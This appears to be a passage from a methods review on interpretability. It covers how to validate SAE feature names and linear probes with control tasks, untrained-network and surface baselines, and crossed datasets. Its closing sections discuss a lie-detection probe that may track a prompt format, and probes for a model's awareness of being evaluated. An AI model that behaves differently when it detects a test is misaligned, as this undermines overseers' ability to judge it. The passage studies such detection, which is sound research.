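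Two cases from *SAEExplainer* (2026) suggest why the harder test is useful. The website Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. It apparently responded to the programming language Dart. Another feature's description was about third-person singular verbs, but the feature responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

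Suppose a feature fires only on Dart code but is named "web development", and 1% of random inactive texts are about web development. A judge using this name would accept all the Dart examples and 1% of the inactive ones, giving an AUROC of 0.995. If the inactive examples were all about web development in other languages, the AUROC would be 0.5.

Random inactive texts are an equally weak test of sensitivity. Only about 0.9% of the texts on which the ambition unit is inactive express ambition, so a random sample of 50 will contain, on average, about 0.45 texts that express it. Even a judge who recognises ambition perfectly would hardly ever see the unit miss it.

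| Measure for the ambition unit | Value |
|---|---|
| Precision | 95% |
| AUROC of the name, for texts that activate the unit against random texts that do not | 0.97 |
| Correlation between ambition and firing over the whole corpus | 0.30 |
| AUROC of the unit, for ambitious texts against other texts | 0.55 |
| Sensitivity | 9.5% |

The first AUROC measures how well the name predicts the activation, and the second measures how well the activation predicts the concept. A researcher who claims that the unit represents ambition usually needs the second.

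A single feature's score can also change a lot if the researcher samples different examples. van der Ben and colleagues tested this on about 250 features from each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured the intraclass correlation of the scores, treating each feature as a group. When they randomly drew new activating examples, the correlation was only 0.18 for Pythia and 0.07 for Apertus with detection scoring, and about zero with simulation scoring. Rewording the name changed the scores much less, with detection correlations of 0.82 and 0.93.

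Averages over many features were more stable. The mean detection score for Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora. However, for every score except fuzzing, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance, so a list of "most interpretable" features from a single draw is unreliable. A low intraclass correlation can arise partly because the features have similar true scores, so that a little noise reorders them. The study also used only one scoring model.

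### Generating text to measure sensitivity

Measuring sensitivity requires new texts with the concept, but a bad name will produce the wrong texts. If a feature does not fire on them, the feature may be insensitive or the name may be wrong. Tian and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by not using a name at all. Their method has four steps:

1. Run two million tokens of text through the network and collect 15 examples that activate the feature. Ten are the strongest, and five are a random sample weighted by activation. Each example is a short extract, with ten tokens on either side of the activating one.
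2. Show the examples to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, with the activating words marked, and ask for new texts that share whatever the examples have in common and vary in the same ways. The model writes ten in one go, which gave more variety than separate requests.
3. Run the new texts through the original network.
4. Record the fraction that activate the feature as its sensitivity.

In preliminary experiments, adding an automatically written description to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

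The main experiment used an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. From 10,000 sampled features, the researchers kept 2,061 that had at least 15 activating examples and still fired on at least 90% of the shortened extracts. Most of these had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

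Ten texts per feature is a small sample, but chance probably doesn't explain most of the low scores. If all 1,347 features fired on 90% of suitable texts, and the ten texts were independent, only about two features would score 0.5 or less. Texts written together may share a fault, so more features than that could score low by chance. For three of the eight interpretable features with a sensitivity of zero, the authors suggest that the activating words came too early in the generated texts, without the context that normally precedes them.

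The new texts are a fair test only if they resemble the examples. To check this, annotators rated 102 texts against a feature's activating examples without knowing where each text came from. The check used only features with high interpretability scores.

| Text that the annotators rated | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generated for the feature, but did not activate it | 62 | 79% "indistinguishable" from the examples |
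| Real activating example | 24 | 83% "indistinguishable" |
| Generated for a different feature | 16 | All "weakly related" or "unrelated" |

This is good evidence that the failures came mostly from the feature. At least one of the annotators was an author, but the blinding should have limited any bias. The new texts also did not simply copy the examples. A new text and an example shared a run of five or more tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real examples. Two new texts shared such a run in 4.3% of pairs, so the new texts were a little less varied than the real ones.

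Features were less sensitive in wider autoencoders, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. One known cause is *absorption*, where a general feature does not fire because a more specific one has. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on algebra if there is also an algebra feature. The network can then still represent mathematics, even though no single feature covers all of it.

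The averages cover only features that passed the filter, which excluded 51% of features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger. The remaining features are relatively common and do not depend on long contexts, so the method may miss features that respond to more complicated properties of a text.

A high score also does not justify giving a unit a broad name. Suppose all 15 examples for a unit labelled "ambition" come from interviews with footballers. The generated texts will probably be about footballers too, so the unit could fire on all ten without responding to ambition elsewhere. The score measures sensitivity to texts like the examples. To claim that the unit is sensitive to ambition in general, a researcher would need to test it on texts about ambition from many other settings.

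### Candidate "reasoning" features

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) apply several of these ideas to the concept of reasoning. Other researchers had found features that were more active on text with written-out reasoning than on ordinary text, and had called them reasoning features. But such text also has a typical style, with many phrases such as "wait" and "let me", and a feature could respond only to that style.

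Ma and colleagues require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions:

- It fires reliably on reasoning and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text that merely contains phrases common in reasoning.
- It stays active when somebody rewrites the reasoning in a different style without changing its logic.

They selected candidates using only the first condition. The reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions (s1K) and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. For each feature, they took the highest activation in each 64-token extract and computed Cohen's *d*, the standardised difference between the two sets. They kept the 100 features with the largest *d*.

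With 1,000 texts per set, the best of 16,384 noise features would have a *d* of about 0.18. The selected features had an average *d* between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model, layer and dataset, so they did respond differently to the two kinds of text, but the reason still had to be tested.

Of the 22 configurations, the 14 main ones combined seven choices of model and layer with the two reasoning datasets. The other eight used three more models or ranked the features differently.

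### Inserting a feature's top tokens

In one experiment, researchers found the tokens and short phrases with the highest average activation for each feature in reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these into ordinary text, typically three tokens into a 64-token extract, and measured how much the feature's activation increased. They tried eight insertion methods, including putting the tokens at the start, scattering them, replacing existing words, and inserting phrases of two or three tokens. They classified each feature by the largest of its eight effects.

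The table adds up the results for the 14 main configurations. Features selected on both datasets count twice.

| Largest effect of insertion (Cohen's *d*) | Class | Features |
|---|---|---|
| At least 0.8 | Token-driven | 614 (44%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 167 (12%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 255 (18%) |
| Below 0.2, or not significant | Context-dependent | 364 (26%) |

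In each of these configurations, 45 to 90% of features were at least weakly token-driven. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43 to 96%. The strength of the effect varied a lot between models. In the two Gemma 2 models, only 1 to 8% of features were in the top class, compared with 23 to 66% in the main configurations.

Taking the largest of eight effects is a form of selection, but noise alone would still create very few token-driven features. With 500 texts in each condition, a single *d* has a standard error of about 0.06. If inserting tokens had no effect, the largest of eight results would average about 0.09, well below the 0.2 cut-off.

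Selecting the best strategy biases the results more for features near the cut-offs. A feature with a true effect of 0.15 for every strategy would have a measured effect above 0.2 about 21% of the time on one strategy, but about 85% of the time on the best of eight if their errors were independent. The class of weakly token-driven features is therefore probably too large, while the 44% of features with large effects should be much less affected. Choosing the best strategy on separate texts from those used to measure its effect would remove the bias.

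A more serious weakness is that the comparison condition used ordinary text with nothing inserted, so part of the increase could come from any interruption of the text. For one configuration where the researchers compared the strategies, putting tokens at the start had the largest effect for about 70% of features. Inserting the same number of unrelated tokens in the same places would show how much of the increase depends on which tokens are inserted.

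A large effect also does not show that a feature responds *only* to tokens. Ma and colleagues give activation levels for layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B on the mathematics dataset, where features were least affected by insertion. The median over features was 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning, so insertion closed only about a third of the gap between the medians. The corresponding means were 417, 550 and 558, which suggest that insertion accounts for almost the whole difference, but a few very active features dominate them. Many of these features may respond both to tokens and to something else, possibly including reasoning.

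Inserted words might even prompt a language model to reason. After "therefore", the model may begin to process the next clause as a conclusion from the previous one. A feature involved in that process could reasonably fire even if the text contains no real argument. One way to check would be to use the same words where they don't link clauses, such as in a vocabulary list. One of the eight strategies was apparently a comma-separated list, so separate results for it would be informative.

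### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues next examined up to 20 context-dependent features per configuration. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, each feature's top tokens and most activating texts, and it proposed what the feature detected, then wrote two kinds of counterexample. False positives were texts without reasoning that were meant to activate the feature, and they succeeded if they reached at least half of its highest activation on the reasoning texts. False negatives were rewritten versions of the top reasoning texts, and they succeeded if they stayed below 5% of that highest activation. Each round produced five candidates of each kind, and the search stopped after three successes of each kind or ten rounds.

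None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations, or of the 126 tested in the other eight configurations, qualified as a genuine reasoning feature.

Three successes in up to 50 attempts is easy to achieve. If a feature responded correctly to 90% of such texts, the search would still find three counterexamples of each kind about 79% of the time. But of the 153 features for which the study reports the number of rounds, 115 needed only one or two. A feature that was right 90% of the time would have about a 0.5% chance of producing enough errors of both kinds in two rounds. The features must therefore have failed on a large share of these texts, although the texts were designed to make them fail.

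The quality of the counterexamples is harder to judge, because it depends on whether they really lack reasoning or really preserve it. Some are convincing. One feature activated on a person's account of filtering a colony's water supply and inspecting its tanks, which uses the adverbs and sequence words of written-out reasoning but contains hardly any inference. Another did not activate on a rewritten division problem, although the text still included the calculation of how many sweets each child would get.

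Others are doubtful. In one "non-reasoning" text, somebody works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for holes near the edge. This is a simple practical inference, so a reasoning feature arguably should fire on it. Conversely, one original text contained a plan for examining ethical problems in AI, while its rewritten version only stated that the risks are greatest during data collection. The rewritten version keeps the topic but loses most of the reasoning, so the feature should not fire on it. Blinded human ratings, like those in the sensitivity study, would show how common such cases are.

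The three conditions may also be too strict for any feature to meet. None of the 374 features passed, which is the expected result if none of them represents reasoning, but also if the test rejects every feature. Running the same procedure on features for a less disputed concept, such as French text, would help distinguish these explanations. If most French features passed, the failure of the reasoning features would be much stronger evidence that they do not represent reasoning.

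### Why sparsity might favour the wording

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features that detect wording. They model the activations on a reasoning text as

*h* = *av*₁ + *bg*,

where *v*₁ is a fixed direction for a cue such as the word "wait", and *g* is the rest of the reasoning, which varies randomly over *k* − 1 other directions. In their model, the autoencoder already has a feature for each direction, and a penalty of *λ* times the sum of the absolute activations keeps it sparse. The best solution then moves every feature's activation towards zero by *λ*/2, and sets it to exactly zero if it was smaller than that.

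When *a* = *b* = 1, *λ* = 0.4 and there are 100 other directions, the cue's activation falls from 1 to 0.8, so the cue keeps 64% of its squared length. The other component has the same expected squared length, but spread over 100 directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each. Most of these values are below the threshold of 0.2, and only about 1% of the component's squared length remains.

This shows how a sparse code can lose information that is spread thinly, but it is weak evidence about reasoning in real models. The random part averages zero in every direction, so the assumption that reasoning has no direction of its own apart from the cue is built into the model. The experiments were meant to test that assumption. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation and accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features, or mixed with cues in a single one.

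### Do the same features appear on both datasets?

In a simpler test that did not depend on inserted tokens or generated text, the researchers compared the top 100 features from the mathematics dataset with the top 100 from the general one. Across six combinations of Gemma 3 model and layer, only 11 to 32 features appeared in both lists. Two random lists would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is greater than chance, but most candidates depended on which dataset supplied the reasoning. Neuron 221 in BERT had a similar problem.

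The small overlap does not prove that the remaining features respond to only one dataset, because a feature in the top 100 on one could rank 150th on the other and still separate reasoning from ordinary text quite well. Selecting features on the mathematics dataset and measuring their *d* on the general one would give a better estimate of how well they generalise. Features that did well on both would be more plausible candidates, but both datasets may share the style of written-out reasoning. Ma and colleagues report that the shared context-dependent features they examined also failed the counterexample test. Testing whether such features respond to reasoning as well as style would require texts in which the two vary independently.

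## What do random labels and surface-only baselines rule out?

A probe with a high score may have learned the task itself instead of finding something the network represents. Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes* illustrates this with an invented language that has three parts of speech, while the network's activations distinguish only two classes of word. If the activations also identify each word, the probe can memorise which words belong to the third part of speech. Its accuracy will then wrongly suggest that the network represents all three.

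Researchers use baselines to catch such cases. They change one part of the study, such as the labels or the network, keep the rest the same, and measure how much of the score remains.

### A random label for every word

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured how much a probe can memorise. The probe's main task was to label each word in a corpus with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag wherever it appeared, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. For example, "run" might be tagged as a preposition in every sentence, whether it is used as a noun or a verb.

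No network can have learned these random labels during its own training, so the probe has to learn them by identifying each word from the network's activations and memorising its tag. At best, the probe correctly labels every test word that also occurs in its training data and guesses the rest.

*Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, an early language model with two layers that use a word's context. They also tested an untrained version of these layers, which received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

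| Activations | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Small neural network | 97.1% | 95.5% | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | Small neural network | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |

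On the first layer, replacing the linear probe with a neural network raised real accuracy by only 0.1 points but control accuracy by more than 21. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to at most 45 reduced control accuracy to 80.6% while real accuracy stayed at 97.2%, so much of the extra capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not help.

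Control accuracy doesn't measure how much of the real score came from memorising, because a probe that can memorise random tags for thousands of words may still have used a simple regularity when one was available. But Hewitt and Liang found some signs that the neural probe combined shallow cues. It often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, perhaps because it had separately detected that the word was a name and that it ended in "s". The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

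Hewitt and Liang's results also complicated a comparison between layers. Earlier studies had found slightly higher part-of-speech accuracy on ELMo's first layer than on its second, so the first seemed to represent parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer might just make it easier to identify the word, because it is closer to the input. Accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. They did not conclude that the second layer is better, and Stanford NLP says that the result "merely reopens the question". The pattern was less clear on their other task, predicting the word that each word depends on grammatically, where selectivity with the simplest probe was 6.7 on the first layer and 6.2 on the second.

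### Control accuracy also depends on the network

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, questioned the idea that a control task measures only the probe. If it did, the probe should do equally well on the control task whichever network supplies the activations. They tested this on GPT-2 and on a copy with randomly reset parameters. They used two ordinary probes and a learned prompt, which is a series of trained vectors placed before the input so that the language model produces the label itself.

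| Method | Trained GPT-2, real task | Trained GPT-2, control task | Reset GPT-2, real task | Reset GPT-2, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 35.8% |
| Small neural network | 94.0% | 69.6% | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Learned prompt | 94.3% | 74.5% | 13.1% | 7.7% |

Resetting the network lowered control accuracy for all three methods. A probe must recognise a word to memorise its tag, and the reset made words harder to recognise.

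The choice of baseline can therefore reverse a ranking. On the trained network, the learned prompt is the least selective method, scoring 19.8 against the linear probe's 40.8. But on the reset network, it barely beats the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that it learns little on its own. That inference is also uncertain. A prompt works through the network's own layers, so resetting them may break the method, and Li and colleagues themselves suggest that noise in the reset network could prevent the prompt from learning.

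This objection matters most when researchers compare networks or layers. A difference in control accuracy between two probes run on the same activations mostly reflects how much each probe can memorise. But when one probe is run on two layers, the difference may reflect how easily it can recognise words in each. For example, the second ELMo layer could be more selective because it represents parts of speech better, or because it has lost more information about word identity.

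### Random labels do not test for confounds

High selectivity also doesn't rule out a confound in the real labels. Suppose that a label has two equally common values and that a confound matches it in every example. A probe that detects only the confound gets 100% on the real labels and about 50% on the control task, because the random labels are unrelated to the confound. Its selectivity is about 50 points, the same as a perfect detector of the concept would get. The film-review probe would also look perfectly selective, because genre predicts all of its real labels but is unrelated to the random ones.

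A control task also has to assign its random labels to something that occurs in both the training and test data. If every text gets its own random label, nothing in the training data helps to predict the labels of new texts, and any probe will score at chance. The researcher therefore has to decide what the probe might have memorised, such as the 16 professions in Hai and Li's study of stereotypes. Giving each profession a random label and keeping the same folds would show whether a probe can reach an AUROC near 1 just by remembering each profession's label.

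Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to measure how decodable 12 concepts become as a language model trains. They choose which repeated item gets a random label to suit the concept. For grammatical concepts, they label each word. For statistics of two or three successive tokens, such as how predictable the last one is, they label each pair or triple.

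### Labels that depend on position

In some studies, the obvious thing for a probe to memorise is a position in the text. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, studied the intermediate steps that a language model writes before answering a question. They inserted the activations from each token of these steps into another run, in which the model had to answer immediately. They labelled the activations "recovering" if the model then answered correctly, and "failed" if not. For layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, linear probes predicted this label on held-out questions with an average AUROC of 0.836 over 25 tasks.

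Activations from earlier positions were more likely to be recovering, so a probe could do better than chance by estimating the position. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes on two altered sets of labels to test this:

- Every position got one random label, shared by all questions. The average AUROC was 0.615.
- The real labels at each position were shuffled among the questions, which kept the success rate at that position but broke the link with any particular question. The average AUROC was 0.552.

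Shuffling labels within positions is the more relevant control here. Assigning a random label to each position creates an irregular pattern over hundreds of positions, which a linear probe may be unable to fit even if it can easily fit a steady decline. Shuffling within positions preserves the actual decline, from which the probe can get roughly 0.552. Position alone therefore explains little of the 0.836.

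However, the control keeps only position fixed. If some questions are easier, more of their activations will be recovering at every position, and a probe could score well by detecting easy questions. Shuffling labels across questions removes this pattern along with any real one, so the low control score doesn't rule out that the probe relies on question difficulty. Shuffling labels within each question would keep difficulty fixed but would no longer control for position. Controlling for both would require shuffling labels among neighbouring positions of the same question.

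### Untrained networks

An untrained-network baseline keeps the architecture, texts, labels and type of probe the same, but removes some or all of what the network learned in training. Li and colleagues reset all the weights. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, so their baseline shows only what the trained contextual layers add.

The two versions of the untrained baseline give very different results. A linear probe scores 0.3 points higher on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained layers, and a neural probe scores 0.1 points lower. For GPT-2, training adds 46 to 51 points with the same two types of probe. The studies used different networks and corpora, but trained word embeddings probably account for much of the difference, because a word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech.

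A high score on an untrained network suggests that the probe doesn't need anything the network learned. A low score doesn't rule out a confound such as topic or formality, because training can make the confound easier to decode too. The gap between the trained and untrained networks may then come entirely from the confound.

### Removing the items that memory can solve

When trained and untrained networks score similarly, the test data may be the reason. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 datasets for edge probing, in which a probe predicts a grammatical or semantic label from only the activations for one or two words or phrases. In many of these datasets, a simple rule that looks up labels in the training data can correctly label a large share of the test items. The share was 97% for part-of-speech tags in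 the Penn Treebank and 71% for names in OntoNotes, another annotated corpus.

They removed these items from the test data and compared BERT and RoBERTa with untrained copies. The table gives some results for BERT with a small neural network as the probe. The accuracies before removal are calculated from the accuracies after removal and the reported percentage drops.

| Task | Items removed | Trained, before and after | Untrained, before and after | Gap, before and after |
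|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (Penn Treebank) | 97% | 97.1%, 84.3% | 82.9%, 48.8% | 14, 35 |
| Types of name (OntoNotes) | 71% | 89.3%, 84.6% | 59.7%, 38.5% | 30, 46 |
| Whether two words are grammatically linked (Penn Treebank) | 68% | 90.1%, 86.7% | 82.2%, 80.1% | 8, 7 |
| Relation between two nouns (SemEval) | 3% | 65.5%, 65.0% | 26.1%, 26.0% | 39, 39 |

Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that the trained networks differ significantly from the untrained ones once these biases are removed. In the examples above, the networks already differed before the items were removed, and removing them made the difference clearer for parts of speech and names. The untrained network's accuracy fell by a larger percentage than the trained one's in 11 of the 17 datasets.

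The filter guarantees part of this widening because it keeps only items on which recalling a label fails, so a probe that relies on memory must do worse on them. The gap on the filtered items is therefore a poor estimate of how much the two networks differ in general. The trained network's 84% on parts of speech is better evidence, because memory cannot explain it. But it comes from only about 1,600 of the original 56,684 test words, and these are unusual because of how they were selected.

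### Classifiers that see only the surface

A surface baseline keeps the texts and their real labels but replaces the activations with shallow properties such as length, punctuation or word counts. Unlike a control task, it can therefore detect some confounds. The ambition probe that used only word embeddings was such a baseline. It reached 87%, so only five points of the full probe's accuracy could be attributed to the network's contextual processing.

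Surface baselines have been especially important in studies of benchmark contamination, which test whether a model saw test questions during training. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) discusses earlier work by Das and colleagues on datasets that separate "seen" from "unseen" texts by date. Das and colleagues could tell the two sets apart without using the model, because older and newer texts differ in topic and style. A published activation probe had an AUROC of 0.698 on one of these datasets, WikiMIA, but only 0.540 and 0.519 on two datasets without a difference in dates. The confound probably explains part of this drop, but the real signal may also have been weak, because the model had seen the texts in those two datasets only once or twice.

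Braun argues that a contamination probe needs two controls. The first repeats the whole analysis with a random label for each question. This should perform at chance, and if it doesn't, information is leaking between the training and test data. The second is the strongest classifier the researcher can build from the surface differences between the suspect questions and a reference set. Braun's classifier combines word embeddings, short character sequences, simple statistics such as length, and the probabilities that a different language model assigns to the text.

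One can then subtract this classifier's accuracy from the probe's and test whether anything remains. Braun tried this on simulated activations with a surface difference but no contamination, where a valid test should give false positives 5% of the time.

| Number of surface features | Accuracy of the surface baseline | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 65.2% | 3% |
| 400 | 60.9% | 53% |
| 1,200 | 57.0% | 99% |

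More features made the baseline weaker because the classifier had to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. A researcher who adds thousands of word counts to be thorough could therefore find an "excess" on a model that never received the questions. Reporting several surface classifiers of different sizes, and comparing the probe with the best one, would make this less likely.

Braun instead tests how the probe's accuracy changes from layer to layer. If it is 62% at an early layer and 70% at a later one, the change is 8 points whatever the surface baseline, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. This works only if the surface difference is equally easy to decode at every layer. In a simulation where it became easier to decode with depth, the false-positive rate rose as high as 72%. Braun therefore splits the reference set into two halves that differ on the surface,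 uses them to estimate the effect of depth, and subtracts that estimate.

On real language models, this correction was noisier than the test itself. The only significant result had a *p*-value of 0.0075 when Braun treated the correction as exact, and 0.0745 after allowing for its uncertainty. Braun reports no evidence of contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated, and leaves open whether models represent familiarity at all.

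Even a well-fitted surface baseline covers only the properties that somebody thought to include. If the probe beats it, the probe may be using the concept or a surface property that the baseline omits. Braun recommends publishing the list of included properties so that others can add to it. If the baseline is as accurate as the probe, that doesn't show that the probe uses surface properties, because two classifiers can both be right 87% of the time for different reasons and may be wrong on different texts.

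### A property that the training task cannot use

Even if a probe passes all these tests and the property is decodable, the network may encode a property that its task does not require. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested for this by retraining the network itself. They call their training sets "control datasets", but these control what the network learns rather than what the probe is tested on.

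Their networks learned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one control dataset, they kept only the 69,652 pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same type of network on the same number of pairs with varied tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present on separate sentences, and did the same for whether the subject or object was singular or plural. The results below are for a recurrent network that averages its activations over the sentence. Chance is 50%.

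| Property | Varied in the network's training data | Constant in the network's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Across four types of network and all three properties, holding the property constant never reduced probing accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Memorising words can't explain this, because the words that carried the property differed between the probe's training and test data.

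Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which Ravichander and colleagues took from a model trained on other text. When the same type of network, trained on all the pairs, started from random embeddings instead, accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining information still did not depend on whether tense was useful. With random embeddings and the smaller datasets, the scores were 63.8% when tense varied and 63.1% when it was constant.

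The rules for selecting past-tense sentences agreed with existing labels only 89% of the time, so tense probably still varied a little. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task, in which a network received two strings of the letters *a* and *b* and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* after the first letter in a random half of the strings. The *c* had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Detection was less reliable in smaller networks.

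A high probing score is therefore poor evidence that a network uses a property, since the score can be almost the same when the property doesn't help with the task. These experiments don't show that the ordinary network ignores tense; only an intervention could test that. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more informative, because a network can hardly rely on information it doesn't encode. However, a probe may also miss encoded information.

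The experiments used small networks and did not include transformers, the architecture of current language models. Language models learn to predict the next token, and almost any property of a text occasionally helps with that, so it would be hard to build a training set in which tense is useless to them. The same gap between encoding and use can still arise on a particular task. A model may encode the tense of a question because tense often matters elsewhere, and answer without using it.

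The table assumes that the probe's real score is clearly higher than the baseline. If it isn't, the explanation in the middle column remains possible but isn't confirmed. Random directions and random concept vectors are baselines for scores that don't come from a trained probe.

| Baseline | Explanation it excludes | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A random label for each word or other repeated item | The probe's ability to memorise labels for those items is enough to produce the score | Any confound in the real labels; memorising some other repeated item |
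| An untrained network | The architecture and input are enough, without training | A confound that training made easier to decode |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | The probe only estimates the position | Anything else that varies between examples at the same position, such as difficulty |
| A classifier on surface properties | The listed properties are enough, as far as the classifier could learn them | Unlisted properties; a baseline weakened by too many features |
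| A network retrained so that the property is useless for its task | The property is equally decodable whether or not the task needs it | A confound in the probing data; a network that encodes the property without using it |

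## How are datasets built that separate a concept from its confounds?

The baselines described so far leave many confounds uncontrolled. A more direct approach is to build data in which the concept and a suspected confound do not always occur together.

### Coinciding and opposing data

Suppose a detector's score rises by *a* when the concept is present and by *b* when the confound is present. If every positive example has the confound and no comparison example does, the average scores of the two sets differ by *a* + *b*. The researcher cannot separate *a* from *b* using this sum alone, so she builds a second dataset in which no positive example has the confound and every comparison example does. The difference is then *a* − *b*. The average of the two differences is *a*, and subtracting *a* from the first difference gives *b*.

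For example, if the positive set scores 10 points higher on the original data and 4 points lower on the opposing data, then *a* = (10 − 4)/2 = 3 and *b* = (10 + 4)/2 = 7. The detector responds to the concept, but more than twice as strongly to the confound.

She needs both datasets. The original data would give the same 10 points whether the detector responded only to the concept or only to the confound. The opposing data show only which effect is larger, and by how much. An AUROC of 0.5 on the opposing data could mean the detector responds to neither property, or equally to both.

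The calculation still works if the two effects interact. Suppose the concept raises the score by *a* without the confound and by *a* + *i* with it. The original data then give *a* + *b* + *i* and the opposing data still give *a* − *b*, so half their sum is *a* + *i*/2, the average of the concept's two effects. The calculation assumes that nothing else changes between the datasets. If the opposing examples come from a different source, other differences between the sources can affect the result.

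Researchers obtain such data in three main ways, shown here with the earlier example of sentiment and genre.

| Design | Example | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | A film review, and the same review rewritten to reverse its opinion | *a*, for film reviews | The rewriting may change something else |
| Crossed design | Favourable and unfavourable texts in both genres | *a*, *b* and their interaction | Some combinations are rare or artificial |
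| Reversed-correlation set | Cheerful news against hostile film reviews | *a* − *b* | It gives *a* only together with the original data |

In a matched pair, everything the two texts share cancels out. *Rift* (2026) shows why this matters for lie detection. A probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every lie followed a prompt that began by inviting the model to play a fiction game, while the honest answers followed short, direct questions. The prompts on the new topics differed in the same way, so the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the game. Asking for some honest answers within the same game would have removed this difference.

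Matched pairs can differ in properties their author didn't control. Heidari and colleagues describe their 16 pairs as matched in style, length and topic, but the two sides of a pair may still differ in formality.

Crossed designs grow quickly with the number of confounds. Crossing a two-valued concept with three two-valued confounds takes 16 combinations. Researchers who suspect several confounds therefore often build a separate reversed-correlation set for each one, which takes less work but does not show what happens when several confounds act together.

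### Crossing evaluation with format

Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, often compare benchmark questions with chat messages. Benchmark questions tend to have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options, so a probe could succeed by detecting the layout. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) paired each context with each format to test whether this happens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

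| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from three benchmarks (MMLU, ARC and GSM8K) | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing dialogue reasoning |
| Deployment | ShareGPT messages rewritten as benchmark questions | First messages from ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats |

The median length was 248 characters for the benchmark questions and 113 for the chat messages. To stop a probe from using length, Devbunova divided the lengths into 30 bins and drew equal numbers of chat messages and benchmark questions from each, which left 1,076 of each. Devbunova did not match the other two kinds of prompt by length. The rewritten messages were slightly longer, and the MuTual lines were shorter.

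Devbunova also had to clean the rewritten messages, because the language model that rewrote them sometimes included an answer. A probe trained on benchmark questions and chat messages classified 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before the cleaning, and 94 to 95% afterwards. The leaked answers had hidden part of the effect of format, presumably because a question that comes with its answer looks less like a test.

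In this standard probe's training data, context and format coincided. Devbunova trained another probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual lines | 0.0% | 100.0% |
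| Chat messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten chat messages | 94.5% | 7.2% |

For the standard probe, benchmark questions and chat messages differ by *a* + *b* = 98.8 points, where *a* is the effect of context and *b* is the effect of format. The two effects oppose each other in the comparison of MuTual lines with rewritten messages, which differ by *a* − *b* = 0 − 94.5 = −94.5 points. Solving the two equations shows that context moves the classification by about 2 points on average and format by about 97. For the other probe, the differences are 98.5 and 92.8, so context moves the classification by about 96 points and format by about 3.

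The standard probe's results were almost the same at the other reported layers. When chat messages were rewritten in an academic tone with their layout unchanged, the probe classified close to 0% of them as evaluation, so it was responding to the template rather than to formal language.

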